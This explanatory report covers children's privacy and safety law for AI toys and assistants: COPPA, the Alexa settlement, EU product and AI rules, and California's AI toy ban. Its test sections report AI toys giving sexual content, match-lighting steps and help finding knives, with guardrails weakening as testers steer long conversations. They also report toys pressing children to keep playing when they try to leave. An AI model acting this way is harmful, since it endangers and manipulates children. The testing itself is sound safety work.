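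Companies now need separate consent from parents before they disclose a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosure for payment, advertising or training AI is never integral. A toy maker that wants to give children's conversations to its model supplier for training must therefore ask parents for that separate consent. A company that trains its own models on recordings it collected needs only the general consent, because it discloses nothing to a third party, although it must tell parents how it plans to use the data. The separate consent therefore gives parents more control over a small toy company that buys its AI from a supplier than over a large one that builds its own.

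The amendments also make it easier for parents to give consent. Parents can confirm it by text message, with a follow-up step, if the company doesn't disclose the child's data. They can also verify their identity with a payment card without paying anything. Neither method helps if the company doesn't know it needs consent.

### Checking a user's age without breaking the rule

Until this year, COPPA discouraged some companies from finding out how old their users were. To estimate age from a voice or a face, a company must first collect a recording or an image. If the user turns out to be under 13, the company may already have collected a child's personal information without a parent's consent. The law firm Cooley calls this a "chicken-versus-egg" dilemma in *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) and reports that FTC leaders acknowledged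 it at a workshop in January 2026. In the 2025 amendments, the FTC had declined a commenter's request for an exception for photographs that companies use to estimate age.

The FTC changed course on February 25, 2026, when it announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience or mixed-audience companies that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary of the policy statement, companies must use the information for nothing else, tell users about it, keep it secure, make sure that vendors protect it and choose a reasonably accurate method. They must also delete it promptly, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. The policy does not cover services primarily directed to children. The law firm Keller and Heckman explains that those services should assume their users are under 13.

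A speaker company could therefore analyze a voice for signs of age without asking a parent first. The FTC's statement doesn't require this check, however, and a company that finds a child must still comply with the rest of COPPA.

The statement also offers less security than an amendment would. GALA notes that the statement creates no rights, that the FTC can still bring individual cases and that the agency plans to review the rule. State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, but the statement describes only what the FTC will do.

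### The Alexa case

The government's case against Amazon is the most useful precedent for household assistants. It began with a 2019 complaint from advocacy groups including Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023). The Department of Justice sued on the FTC's behalf on May 31, 2023, and Amazon settled at the same time.

The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) describes children's products that Amazon launched in May 2018. They included a $70 speaker called the Echo Dot Kids Edition, a free service that let parents control what a child could do with Alexa, and a paid library of audiobooks, stories and games. To use them, a parent created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own profiles.

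Amazon kept these children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless a parent deleted them. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first formally demanded information, the company began offering automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months. But indefinite storage was still the default when the government sued, so Amazon continued to hold the data of thousands of children who no longer used Alexa.

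Amazon said it kept recordings to respond to children's commands, let parents review what their children had said and improve its speech recognition. The government replied that a response takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes required keeping a recording forever. It added that Amazon might want the recordings because children speak differently from adults, which made their voices valuable for teaching Alexa to understand other children. The government did not argue that Amazon could never use the recordings for that purpose.

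The allegations about deletion were more damaging. The Department of Justice alleged that until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a child's recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept a written transcript that it could use to improve its products. The parent could not tell, because the text disappeared from the screen along with the "play" button. The department also alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees could access Alexa users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need to.

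The FTC identified three violations of COPPA in these facts. Amazon had kept children's recordings too long and had failed to honor parents' requests for deletion. It had also given parents an inaccurate notice, since it did not tell them the truth about what deletion meant. Under the settlement, Amazon had to pay $25 million and:

- delete children's inactive Alexa profiles
- stop using location data, voice data or children's data to create or improve products once a customer has asked for their deletion
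- make no false claims about how it handles location and voice data
- tell users about the case
- run a privacy program for location data

The $25 million penalty came to roughly $31 for each child's profile, compared with about a dollar for each Kid Connect account in the VTech case. It was still very little for Amazon, which took in that much about every 35 minutes, based on the annual revenue given in the complaint.

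Amazon denied breaking the law. It said that it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launching Alexa for children, and that it required verifiable parental consent before anyone could turn the service on. It said one reason it kept recordings until parents deleted them was to let parents see how their children used Alexa. It also promised to remove child profiles that had been inactive for more than 18 months, unless parents wanted to keep them.

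Amazon has a reasonable point about consent, because the FTC objected to what Amazon told parents, not to a failure to ask for their consent. Its point about letting parents review recordings is also fair, though that hardly requires keeping a recording of a child who stopped using Alexa years ago. Amazon's reply is weakest on transcripts. It stated that parents can easily delete both recordings and transcripts, but that doesn't answer the allegation that before mid-2019 it kept the transcripts without telling them.

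### A child who has no profile

Amazon knew how old these 800,000 children were because their parents had entered their birth dates. It also sold products that were plainly for children. The government therefore didn't have to show that COPPA covers an ordinary Echo, and the settlement doesn't establish what Amazon owes a child who has no profile but talks to one.

Such a speaker is probably not directed to children, for the reasons given above, so whether the law applies depends on whether Amazon knows that a child is speaking. Amazon might learn this from a parent who tells customer service, or from another company that sends a signal marking the user as a child. The FTC treats such a signal as actual knowledge when an advertising company receives it.

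The law is less clear when a child tells the speaker, "I'm seven." An employee who reviewed that recording would know that a child had probably spoken. If only software processed it, Amazon could argue that nobody at the company knew. The Alexa case did not test this argument, and language models make it harder to defend. If an assistant gives a simpler answer after hearing a child's age, it has used that information, so its maker would struggle to argue that the company didn't have it.

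Knowing that a child lives in the house may not be enough either, because COPPA's test is whether the company knows it is collecting information from a child, and anyone could make the next request on a shared device. Suppose the nine-year-old from the earlier example has a profile on the kitchen speaker, and a classmate visits. The speaker records both children. One of the nine-year-old's parents has agreed to the collection of that child's data and can have it deleted, but nobody has asked the classmate's parents for consent.

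The classmate does have some protection under the FTC Act, which covers users of every age. The government used that law against Amazon's false promises about deletion. It also alleged that some of Amazon's practices were unfair, a charge that doesn't require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Amazon's duty to stop using voice data after a deletion request also protects all Alexa users. But the FTC Act doesn't require a company to get a parent's permission before recording a child, and it sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep the recording.

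### Does the test reward companies for not finding out?

Two hypothetical companies sell identical speakers to the general public. One uses software that estimates age from the voice, and finds that many of its users are children. It must now reach their parents, obtain consent, honor deletion requests and limit how long it keeps the recordings. It also loses the data of every child whose parent refuses or never replies. COPPA requires none of this from the other company, which doesn't check ages, so the company that took more care ends up with higher costs and less data.

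Comments on the 2025 amendments suggest that people in the industry recognize this incentive. The FTC asked whether to exempt services that analyze their audience and find few children. One of the certification programs that the FTC approves to oversee compliance liked the idea because companies could then study their audiences without fear of producing evidence for an enforcement case. Another, kidSAFE, warned that expensive security duties could lead small companies to "turn a blind-eye to children users". The FTC noted that kidSAFE offered no evidence for this. Neither comment proves that companies avoid learning about children, but both programs work closely with companies that must comply with COPPA, so their expectations deserve some weight.

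Most commenters opposed the exemption. They expected companies to manipulate the figures and collect more data about everybody, and they doubted that methods of determining age worked well enough. The FTC dropped the idea, partly because it might have put small companies at a disadvantage.

One defense of the actual-knowledge test is that it gives companies certainty about when their duties begin, because those duties depend on what they already know. Under a looser test, a company might find out only in court that it should have realized a child was using its product. That certainty matters most for small businesses, which cannot easily afford to study their users or defend a lawsuit.

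Privacy is a better reason not to hold companies liable for every child they fail to notice, because the safe course under such a rule would be to identify everyone. A website could ask adults for identity documents or photographs, and a smart speaker could analyze every voice in the room, including those of guests who never agreed to it. One industry commenter told the FTC that encouraging age estimation could also restrict access to lawful speech and produce biased results. Civil liberties groups have long raised free speech and privacy concerns about bills that require or encourage age verification, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026).

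These are good reasons not to make every company identify every user, but they are a much weaker defense for a company that already has strong evidence that a user is a child. If a company estimates its users' ages to choose music or advertising for them, it can use the same estimates to protect them without any new surveillance. The certainty argument is also less persuasive for the largest assistant companies, which have lawyers and research departments and can read the publicly available surveys.

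A test between actual knowledge and a duty to investigate seems possible, such as the UK's test of whether children are likely to access a service. The FTC cannot adopt such a test by amending its rule, because Congress wrote the actual-knowledge test into COPPA itself.

### Where the bills in Congress stand

The main proposal to change the test is COPPA 2.0, which would also extend the law to teenagers. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House never voted on it. That version would have counted knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" as well as actual knowledge. A speaker company might then have duties to a household whose constant requests for cartoons and help with spelling make a child's presence obvious, even if no parent has created a profile. Congress was still debating COPPA 2.0 in August 2026, according to *Children's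 online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026) by Clym, a company that sells compliance software.

Another package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, has gone further this year. The House passed it on June 29 by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). It combines more than a dozen bills and includes safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots. The agreement behind it also covered privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

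Many senators consider a duty of care for online platforms essential, but the House left it out. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before the House passed it, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). On August 5, a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own on addictive design and AI chatbots, setting up a conflict with the House package, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

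## What must a connected toy do to meet safety and security standards, and do the same standards cover a speaker or a car?

Privacy laws like COPPA limit what a company may do with a child's data, while product standards set conditions that a device must meet before it can be sold. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, test the device or pay a laboratory to do so, and keep documents that inspectors can demand later. If the device proves unsafe, the authorities can order a recall.

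A laboratory check before sale could have caught Cayla's open Bluetooth connection before any child took the doll home.

Product rules depend less on the audience than COPPA does. Security rules mostly apply to any connected device, including a home speaker or a phone, though cars have their own. Toy safety rules cover far fewer products, but they come closer to addressing what a device tells a child.

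### Europe's security rules for radio equipment

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers almost anything that uses Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or another radio signal. Since August 1, 2025, it has required internet-connected devices to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and, if they transfer money, guard against fraud. The data requirement also applies to toys, childcare devices and wearables that do not go online by themselves, so it would cover a Bluetooth doll like Cayla.

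The directive states these requirements briefly. Manufacturers find the technical detail in harmonised standards, which European standards organizations write at the European Commission's request. If a device follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The manufacturer can then certify the device on its own. Otherwise, an independent body must examine it.

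EN 18031 has three parts, which cover network protection, personal data and fraud. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) lists all three but limits when manufacturers can rely on them. A manufacturer cannot rely on them if users may choose to have no password. For toys and childcare devices, it also cannot rely on the personal data part unless a parent or guardian can control access.

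Speakers and phones must meet the same three legal requirements as toys. Radio equipment in cars must not harm networks, but the Commission exempted vehicles from the requirements on personal data and fraud.

### Parental control on a bear and on a speaker

Access control means deciding who may use a device's functions and see its data. EN 18031 gives a toy maker several ways to do this. In role-based control, a user's rights depend on their role, such as parent or child. In discretionary control, the owner of a recording or setting decides who else may use it. In mandatory control, one fixed policy applies to everybody.

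The European Commission objected that some of these methods might be incompatible with parental control, but didn't say which. Discretionary control seems the most likely problem, because a child who counts as the bear's owner could let a stranger's phone connect. A fixed policy could also be a problem if only the manufacturer can change it.

Suppose the maker of a talking bear wants to certify the toy itself. It could:

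1. list what needs protection, such as the stored transcripts, the child's age setting and the link between the bear and the app
2. create a parent role with a password that nobody can skip
3. let only the parent connect a new phone, read or delete transcripts and change the age setting
4. test whether a child or a stranger can do any of these things without the password, and keep the results for inspectors

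If the maker leaves out the parent role, it can sell the bear only after convincing an independent body that the toy protects the child's data in some other way.

The speaker's maker must also require a password, so a stranger cannot open the family's account. But the limit concerning parental control applies only to toys and childcare devices. The company can self-certify the speaker if the account holder controls the data and settings, even if it offers parents no special controls. Google and Amazon offer such controls, but not because of this standard.

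Anyone in the kitchen can still talk to the speaker. Access control can keep a neighbor from reading the nine-year-old's questions about Hitler, but it doesn't change the answers the child hears.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include hardware and software. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027.

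From then on, a manufacturer may not sell a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit. It must choose secure default settings and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. It must also tell buyers when the updates will end.

These duties would have helped with the unrepaired Bluetooth flaws in CloudPets, but only while the company stayed in business.

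The act applies a stricter procedure to "important" products, whose manufacturers need an independent assessment unless they have followed a recognized standard or certification scheme. Prighter's *Annex III* lists both internet-connected toys that speak, film or track a child's location and "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, these assistants are products that respond to spoken or written requests and either give access to other services or control devices in the home. The firm gives smart speakers as an example, so they are in the same class as the toys.

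A phone probably isn't in that class, even if it contains the same assistant. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), a product's classification depends on its core functionality. The Commission explains that a smartphone generally doesn't count as an operating system or a password manager just because it contains one. The same reasoning should apply to a phone with Gemini. The phone must still meet the act's security requirements, but its maker can do the assessment itself.

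The recognized standards for connected toys and smart speakers are not ready. ETSI, a European standards organization, has drafted *Cybersecurity requirements for internet connected toys* and *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026). They are among 17 draft standards that will probably be approved between September and November 2026, according to CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards supporting the EU Cyber*.

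The standards need both ETSI's approval and a listing by the Commission in the Official Journal. The Commission had listed none for the Cyber Resilience Act by August 17, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ETSI Opened the Public Enquiry on 17 Draft CRA Product Standards* (2026). If the Commission doesn't list them before December 2027, makers of talking toys and smart speakers may have to compete for the same independent assessors.

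### Security rules in Britain and the United States

Britain started earlier, with simpler rules. Since April 29, 2024, a company that sells connected consumer products there has had to do three things:

- give each device a unique password or let the user set one
- publish a contact for people who want to report security flaws
- tell buyers the minimum period for which it will provide security updates

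These duties come from ETSI EN 303 645, a standard for connected household devices that also covers matters like encryption and deleting personal data. ETSI wrote it for devices such as toys and smart speakers, and has a separate standard for phones. British law makes only part of EN 303 645 compulsory, but applies that part to phones too.

The reporting contact would have helped the people who tried to warn the company behind CloudPets. But the password rule probably would not have kept Cayla off the market, because the doll's fault was not a weak password. A British company can satisfy the rule on updates by announcing that it will provide them for only a very short period.

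The British rules depend on a product's intended users in one case. They exempt laptops, and tablets that cannot connect to a mobile network, unless the manufacturer designed them exclusively for children under 14. A family tablet that a child uses every day can therefore be exempt from rules that apply to a children's tablet with the same hardware.

The United States has no comparable federal security law for consumer devices in general. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark. A toy or speaker that met the program's security criteria could carry the label, along with a code that buyers could scan for details such as how long the product would get updates. The program was not meant for cars and probably doesn't cover phones. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the program, withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the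 mark.

### Why cars have separate rules

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, and Britain has taken motor vehicles out of its product security regime. Both exclusions are meant to avoid duplicating a cybersecurity rule that vehicle regulators already have. That rule, UN Regulation 155, is an international agreement on approving vehicles and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

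The regulation requires a carmaker to first show the approval authority that it has a system for managing cybersecurity, from a car's design until after its sale. The carmaker must then identify the threats to each vehicle type, reduce them, test its security measures and keep watching for attacks. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. The United States doesn't apply either regulation, and its federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

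Under Regulation 155, a built-in voice assistant matters mainly as a possible way into the car's other systems. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through entertainment apps and theft of the owner's personal information. These priorities are sensible, since an attacker who reached the brakes could kill someone. But the regulation has no equivalent of the parental control that EN 18031 calls for in a toy, and it does not cover the answers the assistant gives a child.

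| Security rules | Talking toy | Home speaker | Phone | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU radio equipment rules, since August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Network protection only |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | Yes, as an important product | Yes, as an important product | Yes, probably as an ordinary product | No |
| ETSI EN 303 645, voluntary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK product security regime, since April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
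| US Cyber Trust Mark, voluntary | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | No | No | No | Yes, where countries apply it |

### What toy safety law requires of a toy that talks

A toy bear could meet every security rule in the table and still give a child dangerous advice. Toy safety law is a more natural fit for that risk because its purpose is to prevent harm to the child.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), known as the Toy Safety Regulation, will replace the EU's 2009 toy directive on August 1, 2030. It covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14, even if they also have other uses. A product counts as intended for play if a parent could reasonably assume so from its functions, dimensions and characteristics, so labeling a talking bear "not a toy" probably wouldn't exempt it.

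The regulation does not cover general electronic equipment, such as computers and game consoles, unless the manufacturer designed it specifically for children and it has play value on its own. This excludes ordinary speakers and phones. A family car is also excluded because it is not a toy. A children's edition of a speaker might qualify if a child would play with the device itself. Computer games and similar software are not toys, so the same language model could be part of a toy when a child talks to it through a toy bear but fall outside the regulation when the child uses it in an app.

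Before selling a toy, the manufacturer must analyze its hazards and how children might be exposed to them. If the toy falls under the EU's AI, cybersecurity or radio equipment laws, the manufacturer must also consider children's particular vulnerabilities. The European Parliament's *Toy safety* gives the example of making sure, where appropriate, that digital toys don't endanger children's mental health.

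The regulation mentions this risk only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. Its binding rule is that a toy must not endanger anyone's health or safety in foreseeable use, bearing in mind how children behave. Given the recital, a regulator could reasonably read "health" to include mental health.

This rule applies for as long as people can be expected to use the toy. If a remote update made a toy bear unsafe, its maker could not defend itself by citing tests from before the sale. The authorities can also act against a dangerous toy even if it meets all the detailed requirements.

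Those detailed requirements cover hazards like choking, noise and toxic chemicals. They don't cover AI hazards, because the European Parliament and Council left those to the AI Act. An inspector can therefore measure whether a toy bear is too loud, but has no similar limit for checking what it says.

The lack of a limit could also affect who assesses the bear. A manufacturer may certify a toy itself only if it has followed recognized standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements identified in its assessment. If the manufacturer of a talking bear identifies a risk to mental health that no standard covers, the wording seems to require an independent examination. But a recital refers only to standards for the "particular" safety requirements, which don't include AI, so a manufacturer could argue that the existing toy standards are enough.

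The EU's general product safety law, in force since December 2024, covers speakers and phones. Murphy-O'Connor, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on General Product Safety Regulation*, describes it as a safety net for all consumer goods except food. Companies must assess the risks of their products, recall dangerous ones, and consider children as a vulnerable group. A recital extends this last duty to mental-health risks from connected products that are likely to affect children, whether or not they are toys. This is the most promising European product rule for an assistant in a kitchen speaker, but it is very general, and a regulator would still have to show that a conversation made the speaker unsafe.

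American toy law is further from addressing conversation. ASTM F963, a standard that Congress made mandatory in 2008, covers physical hazards such as small parts, magnets, batteries, flammability and noise in toys for children under 14. An independent laboratory must test products meant primarily for children 12 or younger, and the manufacturer or importer must certify them. Speakers, phones and cars are not toys under this standard.

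The Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces ASTM F963 and can act against other dangerous consumer products, including speakers and phones but not cars. In 2018 it said it did not consider data security and privacy problems in connected devices to be hazards for it to address. Its work concerns injury, illness and death, so it could recall a toy bear with an overheating battery. It might also have a case if the bear told a child to do something that caused a physical injury, but its powers would be much harder to apply to an unsettling conversation.

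### When the AI Act treats a toy as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed safety duties on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a toy is high-risk if the law requires a third party to assess the toy and the system is either a safety component of the toy or the toy itself.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates and some of the wording. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI in products such as toys now begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

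A safety component is a part meant to prevent harm to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes software that recommends music in a connected toy, because a bad recommendation doesn't hurt anyone.

A language model that talks to a child is a harder case. The Commission's draft treats incorrect outputs as possible failures, and psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. Software can be a safety component even if its purpose is harmless. For example, software that makes a gas appliance more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a storytelling model would be one if a wrong answer could realistically lead a child to swallow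 something poisonous.

A manufacturer could reply that the danger has to be more than theoretical. It could also argue that a model that gives a fluent but harmful answer has not malfunctioned, because it was built to produce fluent text. The second argument seems weak, because the draft expressly includes incorrect outputs. But the draft is less clear about answers that are accurate but frightening or manipulative.

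The high-risk rules could give companies a reason not to add AI content filters. A filter that stops a toy bear from giving dangerous instructions is probably a safety component, because the company intends it to prevent harm. Without a filter, the toy can be covered only if a failure of the language model itself would endanger a child. The more careful company could therefore find it harder to avoid the high-risk rules, much as a company that checks ages can take on more duties under COPPA.

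The assessment condition is easier for a toy to meet than it first appears. Many toy makers can certify their own products by following recognized standards, but according to both the Toy Safety Regulation's recitals and the European Commission, doing so doesn't stop a toy's AI from being high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence*, calls the draft's interpretation of this condition expansive and advises businesses that thought their products were exempt to check again. The consultation on the draft closed on July 23, 2026, and the Commission could still narrow its interpretation.

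A speaker or phone is unlikely to be high-risk on this ground. The Commission expects most AI in smart-home appliances not to count as a safety component, except where foreseeable use, particularly by children, makes a failure dangerous. Even then, the condition about assessment would be hard to meet. EU radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess a device's physical safety themselves, and under the 2026 amendments an independent assessment doesn't count if its only purpose is to address risks other than health and safety. An assessment of how well a speaker protects personal data would therefore probably not count.

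AI that controls a car's steering or braking can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the Act's detailed duties don't apply to it directly. The EU is supposed to build those requirements into vehicle law instead. An assistant that only answers questions would probably not count as a safety component.

If a toy bear's AI is high-risk, its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records and make the system suitably accurate and secure. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. The amendments let a company keep selling a type of AI system without meeting these requirements if that type was on the market before August 2, 2028, and its design doesn't change significantly. A toy maker that replaces its language model after that date might lose this exemption, since a new model can change almost everything the toy says.

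### Standards for conversation

ETSI's draft toy standard, *Cybersecurity requirements for Internet connected toys covered by Directive 2009/48/EC* (2026), is unlikely to fill the gap. Its title limits it to cybersecurity, and it is meant to help manufacturers comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. The public consultation ran from August 9 to October 8, according to the notice for the draft. Such a standard can make it harder for a stranger to take over a toy bear's voice, but it gives the manufacturer little help in deciding what the bear should say about death or a parent's divorce.

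The 2026 amendments to the AI Act may lead to standards that include tests of a toy's answers, at least for toys whose AI is high-risk. The amendments oblige the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the high-risk rules and with product laws, such as toy safety law, at the same time.

Such tests would be harder to design than a test for noise or small parts. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and a long conversation may go wrong in ways that a single question doesn't reveal. The company that supplies the model may also replace it after the laboratory has finished testing. The Toy Safety Regulation requires a review of the independent examiner's certificate when the toy's components change, and at least every five years. The regulation doesn't settle whether a language model on a remote server is a component of the toy.

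## What have tests of AI toys found, and why did California suspend their sale?

Toy safety standards don't test what a toy tells a child, so consumer groups have devised their own tests. The results helped persuade California to ban the sale of toys with companion chatbots for four years, starting on January 1, 2027.

### Why a script is easier to check

Mattel could read all of Hello Barbie's lines before it sold the doll. The maker of an AI toy can't do that, because the language model composes each reply after the child has spoken. Most models also choose their words partly at random. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which reports toy tests for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), found that the same question did not always get the same answer. A toy that answers a question safely in a test may therefore still answer it unsafely when a child asks.

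Companies try to prevent bad replies with guardrails, such as training the model to refuse certain subjects and filtering what it produces. These guardrails tend to weaken in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Guardrails are especially likely to fail when questions get bolder gradually, probably because the model receives the earlier conversation along with each question, so a slightly bolder question follows naturally from what came before.

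A toy with little memory avoids some of this trouble because its conversations have fewer ways to drift, though this also makes it a dull companion. Miko 3, a small robot with a screen, usually treated each question as the start of a new conversation. When a researcher told it his favorite color and then asked what the color was, the robot couldn't answer.

### PIRG's test of four toys

Murray and colleagues bought four toys that cost between $97 and $199. One of them, Robot MINI, couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. The researchers asked the other three where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. The researchers also brought up sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in sessions lasting ten minutes to an hour.

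| Toy | Marketed for | Language model | Dangerous objects it helped find | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket | Ages 3 to 12 | Not specified, though Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among companies that may receive data | Plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Ages 5 to 10 | Not specified | Plastic bags and matches | Remembered a few exchanges at most |
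| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear | No stated age | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, with others available | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Became sexually explicit |

In short exchanges, all three toys mostly avoided adult subjects. Kumma tended to give a little information before changing the subject. When asked about cocaine, for example, it said cocaine was a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun.

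Kumma did much worse in long sessions. In one, a researcher chatted about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and innocent ideas for a date, then mentioned kink. The bear described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions it introduced explicit ideas that the researchers hadn't raised. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. In the most explicit conversation, the researcher had persistently steered the bear toward sex.

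The bear also explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups. The researchers had by then switched it to a model from Mistral, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the answer in its analysis of the ban just after describing Kumma as a toy that runs on GPT-4o. Kumma gave troubling answers with models from two suppliers, which suggests that changing suppliers is not enough to make a toy safe.

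Some of the less shocking results may matter more in ordinary homes, because every child has to stop playing at some point, while few will ask a teddy bear about kink. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it replied that it would be very sad. When a researcher wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Curio's rocket sometimes responded to a goodbye by suggesting another activity.

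The test also revealed privacy problems like those regulators had seen in earlier toys. Curio's rocket listened whenever it was on and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. Kumma recorded only while someone held down a button in its paw, which is the safest arrangement, but its setup used an unsecured wireless hotspot. In theory, a stranger could have connected to the bear or seen the data it collected, much as with Cayla.

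### What happened to Kumma

A day after PIRG published its report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension, so it is unclear whether bears already in children's homes stopped working. The National (2025) reported that FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear and changed it after an internal safety audit. FoloToy also switched to another model supplier, according to PIRG's account in LexisNexis.

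The Kumma bear was on sale again within about a month. PIRG retested it in December 2025 and found that it no longer gave lessons on matches or kink. When PIRG tested it again in November 2026, it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

This was far quicker than the cases against VTech and Cayla. OpenAI only had to prove that its customer had broken its terms, not that anyone had broken a law.

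But public criticism worked less well on Alilo. In December 2025, PIRG also reported sexual content from the company's Smart AI Bunny, which was marketed for children as young as 3. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but a year later the toy was giving advice on padded cuffs and safe words, and telling researchers where to find bleach and knives.

### Tests in 2026

In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Miko 3 and two plush toys, Bondu and Curio's Grem. Researchers asked the toys prepared questions and also played with them freely. They rated 27% of the toys' replies as inappropriate for children, including some that involved self-harm, drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play. The organization advised against AI toys for children aged 5 and under and urged caution for those aged 6 to 12.

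PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Alilo's bunny and a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs both gave sexually explicit answers, and the panda also gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The guardrails on both toys became less reliable as conversations continued. The Ropet Kamomo unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode that the company claims prevents this.

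Journalists have found other kinds of failure. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reports that a toy called Miiloo repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Tangermann's (2026) *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* reports that NBC also got a plush cat from Contixo to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

### How far these results go

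A single transcript is enough to prove that a toy can give a dangerous answer, or to disprove a company's claim about its toys. For example, Curio states in its app that its toys don't discuss violence, but its rocket toy talked cheerfully about dying gloriously in Norse battles.

These tests can't establish how often children hear such things. The testers were adults, and many of them were looking for weaknesses. The sample was also small. More than 1,500 AI toy companies operate in China alone, according to SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*, and three or seven products can't represent a market of that size, even though PIRG chose its toys to cover different kinds of companies.

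The 27% figure is a share of the toys' replies, many of them to questions designed to test the toys. Common Sense Media contrasts it with a survey in which 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the two percentages measure different things, because the survey counted parents who knew of at least one inappropriate reply. The survey isn't very reassuring either, since a third of these parents weren't sure whether their child's toy had ever said anything inappropriate.

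Studies of real children would help more, but they are few and small. Dangol and colleagues watched eight children test and provoke Curio's toys, so some children also push a toy toward its limits, as adult researchers do. Those children were between 6 and 11, so the study leaves out the three-year-olds for whom companies advertise some of these toys.

Test results also go out of date quickly. The Kumma bear on sale in December 2025 looked the same as the one PIRG criticized that November, but it was a different version.

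### What California banned

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867 in early 2026. The Senate passed it unanimously and the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Padilla's office. The governor signed it on September 10.

Under SB 867, nobody may make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possess one in order to sell it, or offer one to a retailer. The ban ends automatically on January 1, 2031. Families may keep the toys they already own.

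The law counts as a toy any physical item "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". The definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243, a California law of 2025 that Padilla also wrote. It is an AI system that:

- people can use in ordinary language
- gives adaptive, human-like responses
- can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features
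- can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions

The definition excludes bots used only for purposes like customer service, bots that can discuss only the video game they belong to, and some stand-alone speakers.

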